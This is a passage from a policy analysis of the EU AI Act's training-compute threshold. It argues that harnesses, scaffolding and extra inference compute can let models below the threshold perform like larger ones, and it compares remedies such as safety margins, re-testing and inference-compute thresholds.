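- **Match the attacker.** Suppose the risk scenario involves a criminal group that can write its own hacking tools. The evaluators then need a harness at least as good as the one that group could build.
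- **Match the expected use.** If the provider plans to sell a coding agent with a shell and a search tool, the evaluators need equivalent tools. They must also consider products that use similar models, if the provider knows of them and can't rule out a similar use.

Neither standard clearly covers a harness that someone invents a year later. The Code partly addresses this by requiring a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment and for evaluators failing to get the model's best performance.

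The Code also requires enough engineering support to find software faults that would make a model look weaker than it is. Providers must describe their elicitation to the EU's AI Office and supply at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation. Five samples would probably reveal a fault as common as the one on tau-bench, where the grader skipped 49% of the Generalist's conversations. The chance that the grader had scored all five is $0.51^5$, or about 3%. But a fault that affected 5% of runs would be missing from all five samples 77% of the time.

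Developers' practice is harder to judge than the rules. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares the reported methods of eight developers with these requirements. It lists tests of hacking ability with flexible token limits, and tests related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons that allowed five attempts. Both methods give the model more inference compute, which is useful, but a model with plenty of tokens and poor tools may still perform well below its best.

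### One model on both sides of the line

Consider a model trained with $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP, which is 40% of the amount that triggers the presumption. Suppose a harness is worth five times the training compute on some benchmark (a compute-equivalent gain of 5). Then

$$5 \times 4\times10^{24} = 2\times10^{25}$$

On that benchmark, the model performs like one trained with twice the threshold amount, though it is still legally below the threshold. Any gain above 2.5 would have made it perform like a model above the threshold. With a gain of 20, a model trained with $5\times10^{23}$ FLOP would perform like one at the threshold. The guidelines allow providers an error of 30% when they estimate training compute, and leverage can easily have a larger effect than that.

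This result holds only for that benchmark. Davidson and colleagues found that putting solved examples in the prompt gave a gain of over 26 on one benchmark and about 2 on two others. A gain of 2 would put the model at $8\times10^{24}$, below the threshold. The same weights and harness can therefore fall above or below the threshold depending on the benchmark, and a regulator would have to choose which benchmark to use.

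Larger models can use the harness as well. If it multiplied every model's effective training compute by five, a model trained with $10^{25}$ FLOP would perform like one trained with $5\times10^{25}$, and the smaller model would be as far behind as before. The legal definition of high-impact capabilities is relative to the most advanced models, and a harness that helps every model equally doesn't change which ones are the most advanced.

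Interface leverage can change which models are dangerous. A model that can guide someone through making a weapon is no safer because a better model exists. The Code lists several risks of this kind, including chemical and biological attacks and large cyberattacks. The compute threshold can therefore become less reliable for finding every model that could do serious harm, even if it still identifies the leading models well.

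### Why regulators count training compute

Training compute is unusually easy to estimate, and developers know roughly how much they will use before training starts. The European Commission notes that it combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number, and calls it an imperfect proxy for capabilities but currently the most suitable one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) summarises the usual argument for regulating compute. Large training runs need buildings full of chips that use a lot of power, so governments can detect them. Governments can also restrict access to the chips and count the operations.

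None of this works for harnesses, because anyone with a laptop can write one as simple as mini-SWE-agent. Developers can also replace a harness in an afternoon, whereas a model's weights usually stay in use for months. A law that classified the model and harness together would have to deal with scores as different as the 62.7% and 98.6% that GPT-6 Astra got on ARC-AGI-3 with different harnesses.

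Another advantage of classifying by weights is that few companies are involved. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 20 organisations with a model trained on more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Those organisations can afford months of safety testing, while most of the students and small firms that write harnesses cannot.

Experiments also partly support focusing on models. When a study includes both weak and strong models, the choice of model usually affects the score more than the choice of harness does, as in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*. Training compute isn't the only reason models differ, but a regulator picking out the strongest of hundreds of models would learn more from training compute than from a list of harnesses.

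Supporters can add that the threshold decides only which models deserve closer attention. It doesn't establish that a model is dangerous, and a provider can dispute the presumption. On this view, it is sensible to leave the harness out of the first step, because the detailed evaluation comes afterwards and, under the Code, includes tools and scaffolding.

A weakness in the argument is that regulators have to trust the compute figure a company reports, even though the figure is objective in principle. Ansari points out that the EU and the UK rely on figures or cooperation from developers, as the US did under an executive order it has since revoked. None had an independent technical way to confirm how much compute a training run had used.

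### What the threshold misses

The best-developed objection concerns inference compute. Ord gives the example of a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference compute and performs like one trained with $10^{27}$. His rule of thumb actually gives a slightly lower figure:

$$24 + 0.7\times4 = 26.8$$

This is about $6\times10^{26}$ FLOP, still 60 times the EU threshold. The same rule implies that a gain of 5 in the worked case above would take about ten times the usual inference compute.

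Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more inference compute than is optimal for a model's size usually reduces the training compute needed for the same performance by a factor of about 100. Most abilities level off beyond that point, but in mathematics and programming, much more inference compute can reduce the training compute needed by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. A developer could therefore train a model that stays below the training-compute threshold and make up the difference with more inference compute when customers use it.

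Ansari (2026) makes the broadest version of the argument in *Beyond Training*. He says that an agent's capability lies as much in its scaffolding as in its model, and that existing thresholds ignore everything that happens after training. He also calls the idea that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier". He is right if "determines" means that nothing else matters. But training compute may still predict capability well across the whole range of models, and the crossed experiments suggest that the model still matters a great deal.

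These papers are also mostly about additional computation, which is only one source of leverage. Pistillo and Villalobos name scaffolding as a subject for further research but don't study it, so we can't use their estimates to work out how much a search engine or a better memory would add.

Defenders of the threshold have two good replies. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves doubt that companies would often use this loophole, because it makes every request more expensive. Ord also accepts that many methods stop helping after a point, so extra inference compute can't make up for every weakness in a model.

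The cost argument is much less reassuring about deliberate misuse. Ord notes that someone could use an enormous amount of inference compute on a few important tasks and run everything else normally. A criminal looking for one serious software flaw doesn't need the system to be cheap enough for millions of people to use. High costs would still rule out many such attackers, but not a well-funded group.

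A more basic problem with defending the threshold as only a first filter is that later testing can't help with a model the filter never selected. The model in the worked case would be exempt from the Act's systemic-risk evaluations unless the Commission designated it, so its provider might never test it with the harness that makes it dangerous. This is the strongest objection to the present arrangement, because it applies even if every large provider follows the Code perfectly.

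A lower threshold would cover more of these models. At the end of 2024, Pistillo and Villalobos counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above $10^{24}$ FLOP, so lowering the threshold tenfold would have added only a manageable number. There are certainly more now, and testing them all would cost more.

But much of the pressure in Europe is to regulate fewer models. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, people who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have these duties. They doubted that $10^{25}$ FLOP would remain a suitable threshold. Ansari cites a proposal to raise it to $10^{26}$. Frontier training runs have grown quickly, so a higher threshold would make sense if the aim is to cover only the leading models. But the presumption would then not apply to a model trained with $9\times10^{25}$ FLOP, and a gain of 5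 would make that model perform like one trained with $4.5\times10^{26}$.

Article 51 of the Act, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, requires the Commission to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and other indicators, when they no longer reflect the state of the art. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal Commission note that made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk. In April, Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon exceed the threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. Changing the threshold would be simplest, but adding benchmarks would do more to address leverage, because a benchmark score can include the effect of the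 harness.

### Comparing the remedies

Several changes could reduce the gap. They would place the work on different people, and none would cover every kind of leverage.

| Remedy | Who would do the work | Leverage it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Test the weights with the best known harness | Model developer and outside evaluators | Secret harnesses and those nobody has built yet |
| Require safeguards before the model reaches the danger level | Model developer, with a regulator checking the margin | Gains larger than the margin |
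| Classify each deployed system | Company that deploys the system | Private harnesses on a user's own computer |
| Set thresholds for inference compute | Cloud companies and others that run models | Gains that need no extra computation |
| Re-test when harnesses improve | Model developer, or a public body if the developer can't | Gains that appear between tests |

**Testing with the best known harness** keeps the duty with the companies most able to carry it out. The best harness varies with the task, so evaluators would need several. They should also rerun each harness with a very weak model, or they might attribute to the weights something the harness does by itself. Restricting one model won't do much good if a harmful program works with any model, or without one.

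A safety margin is meant to cover harnesses that evaluators don't have. Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stricter security once it can solve 60% of a set of hacking tasks. With a ten-point margin, the developer would apply the stricter measures at 50%. A model that solves 42% under the best current harness would not trigger them. If a new harness added 12 points, the model would reach 54%, still below 60%. If it added 25 points, the model would reach 67%, and the margin would have been too small.

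Gains of that size do happen. Changing two settings added 25 points to GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. A margin wide enough to allow for every such gain might cover almost all capable models, so developers need some evidence of how much harnesses for dangerous tasks have improved. The European Commission's Code requires a suitable margin but gives no number.

**Classifying the deployed system** would be the most direct way to account for leverage, because the regulator would look at the complete product. It suits tools with a specific dangerous use, such as an agent sold for breaking into computer networks. As a general rule it would be very expensive, because one model can be part of thousands of products and every harness update could require a new assessment. Small companies would have to test for weapons risks, which they may not be competent to do. Someone who downloads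 a model and builds a harness at home to commit a crime would ignore the assessment requirement.

**A threshold for inference compute** could work as Pistillo and Villalobos propose, by converting any inference compute above the optimal level into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the model's total. In their example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ FLOP uses $10^{15}$ FLOP per request instead of $10^{11}$. They call this an increase of three orders of magnitude, although it is four, and treat it as equivalent to using 100 times as much training compute. The model then counts as one trained with $10^{26}$ FLOP, which exceeds the EU threshold.

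In the worked case, this rule would be very sensitive to inference compute. The model is only a factor of 2.5 below $10^{25}$, and at the exchange rates that Pistillo and Villalobos give, about 2.5 to 4 times the optimal inference compute would close that gap. A customer who asked for four attempts instead of one could move the model into the stricter class, and the developer might not know. Ord objects more generally that a rule like this would regulate dangerous uses of an object, which is harder than regulating dangerous objects, as the present rules do.

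Counting inference compute would also miss some of the largest gains from a harness. Retained reasoning and compaction raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 while reducing its token use, so the better harness would look less worrying by that measure.

Ord suggests a compromise with two thresholds. The law would cover every model trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, and also models above a lower threshold, such as $10^{24}$ FLOP, if their developers had trained them to make good use of large amounts of inference compute. The rule would still classify models, so a regulator wouldn't have to monitor each request. But reasoning models are now so common that the second condition would exclude few leading developers. The rule might therefore work much like a single threshold of $10^{24}$ FLOP, which would cover the model in the worked case.

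Monitoring how people use models is at least partly feasible on commercial services. Ansari assessed 20 methods for monitoring, verifying or restricting inference and found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, though a regulator could not necessarily rely on it. He judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself. He also assumed that a major commercial provider runs the model, so his ratings provide little evidence about monitoring people who use their own hardware. Checking individual requests would raise privacy problems that counting the operations in a training run largely avoids.

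Re-testing measures the effect of harnesses invented after release, whereas developers have to set a safety margin before they know how large the gains will be. The European Commission's Code already asks for lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points that the provider sets in advance. These points can be based on time, inference compute or new abilities to act, such as access to tools. Providers must also review their safety framework at least once a year, which is a long interval for software that changes so quickly.

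A measured improvement would be a better trigger. A provider could run new public harnesses on a small fixed set of tasks and repeat the full evaluation whenever the score rose by more than half the safety margin. That would leave some room for error before the model reached the danger level and avoid repeating expensive tests after every minor update.

Re-testing works best when the developer still controls access to the model. If a new harness makes a hosted model dangerous, the developer can restrict certain requests, add monitoring or withdraw the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer can warn others about a bad result but can't recall the copies. Developers who plan to publish weights therefore need a wider safety margin to allow for every harness that anyone might build later.
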